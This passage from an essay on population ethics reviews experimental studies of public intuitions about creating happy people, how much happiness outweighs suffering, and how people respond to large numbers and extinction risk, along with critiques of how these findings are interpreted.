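Stijn Bruers evaluated the work for the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, and has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality. He expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose, but an experiment that offers one addition at a time can't test that. Roberts and Meacham think the right answer depends on those alternatives too. Reinstein, summarising the evaluations, calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

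### How much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering

In another of the experiments, 474 participants considered a world of 1,000 people, or a single life. The happy people in the world felt as if they were always falling in love, and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought the world was better than no world only if about 76% of its people were happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The average answer for the share of happy moments needed in a life was almost the same.

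Torture may be more intense than love, so the researchers told 278 other people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average fell to 62%, about one and a half happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, which is what the total view implies.

These ratios imply that the happy world is better even if some of its people are miserable. The earlier version, with 995 happy people and five in torment, has 199 happy people for each miserable one. The averages are also far from lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh a single tortured life. But averages can hide a minority who hold that view.

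People also become much more cautious when they have to act. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a question in the same research project about pressing a button to create a new world. People wanted that world to have about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In an older pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, 13 of 14 participants said no number of people enjoying a minute of pleasure would make them inflict a minute of intense pain on someone else. The happy world still meets the 100-to-1 ratio, but Roberts's and McMahan's planet, with 950 happy settlers and 50 miserable ones, doesn't.

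So the same research can seem to support opposite conclusions. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* criticises the philosopher William MacAskill for reporting the symmetrical judgements about adding one person, even though they come from one specific question. Someone who reported only the 100-to-1 ratio would be just as selective. Pressing the button makes you responsible for the suffering, so people who answer cautiously may be following a rule against causing harm rather than judging which world is better.

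### Whether these intuitions are reliable

Caviola and Greene point out in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that when a theory conflicts with our intuitions, either could be wrong. People who hold the total view often think the intuitions are wrong, because we respond so weakly to large numbers. In one study, people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

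Another of the 2022 experiments shows how this might affect judgements about the future. Participants chose between two civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. A rating above 4 means they preferred the larger:

| Sizes compared | Everyone happy | Everyone neutral | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
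| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

People's weak response to large numbers would explain why the preference for more happy people fades, but not why it reverses at a billion. Some participants worried about crowding, although the instructions ruled it out, and the neutral column shows the same shift towards smaller civilisations. Relative to that column, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 to 0.23, and the preference for fewer unhappy people from 1.61 to 1.16. Suffering matters more than happiness at every size. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that some philosophers have explored similar views. One example is Parfit's upper limit on the value of happiness, with no limit on the badness of suffering.

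People's weak responses to large numbers mainly undermine objections to adding up welfare. Participants preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion people at +50, although the second group has 500,000 times as much total happiness. If they couldn't grasp the size of a billion, their preference is poor evidence against the total view. That would support the reply Karnofsky's utilitarian gave to the Repugnant Conclusion. But the same argument doesn't apply to neutrality about creating happy people, because the judgement that even one missing person is no loss doesn't involve large numbers.

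The studies weaken the case for the average view. Participants tended to prefer a world of 1,000 people at happiness level −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first thousand, apparently because the average was better. But when asked in general terms whether adding such people would be good, participants said it would be bad. In the experiments where the average and total views conflicted, asking people to reflect instead of answering intuitively moved them towards the total view. In the 2019 studies, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Neither effect was large, and people who stop to calculate may just be better at applying the total view, whether or not it is true.

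A different argument against neutrality itself is that we may overlook people who will never exist because we can't picture them, as we can the victims of a catastrophe. The effect of the reminder supports this. The argument also weakens Benatar's comparison between suffering people in a distant country and happy people missing from an uninhabited island, because the sufferers are real and easy to imagine.

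But picturing absent people can also mislead us. The dispute is over whether Lucy, one of the 1,000, can lose anything. Once we name her and imagine her 80 good years, we can easily feel that the conversion takes them from her, as it takes 40 years from Ruth. A vivid description of utopia could have the same effect, so the jump to 77% may partly reflect people treating its inhabitants as if they already existed.

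Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) report that people's moral attitudes typically favour the present over the future. If that is a bias, it is a problem for presentists but not for necessitarians, who give full weight to future people who will exist whatever we do.

Coleman and colleagues tried to correct people's thinking about large risks. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This lowered the median probability at which those participants would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. In another experiment, a short course taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Neither exercise made people give extinction more priority over healthcare, education and similar issues.

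These exercises had no effect, which makes it harder to argue that people don't put extinction first mainly because of poor arithmetic. But a short lesson may be too weak to change a settled opinion. People can also think extinction would be far worse than anything else while doubting that governments know how to prevent it.
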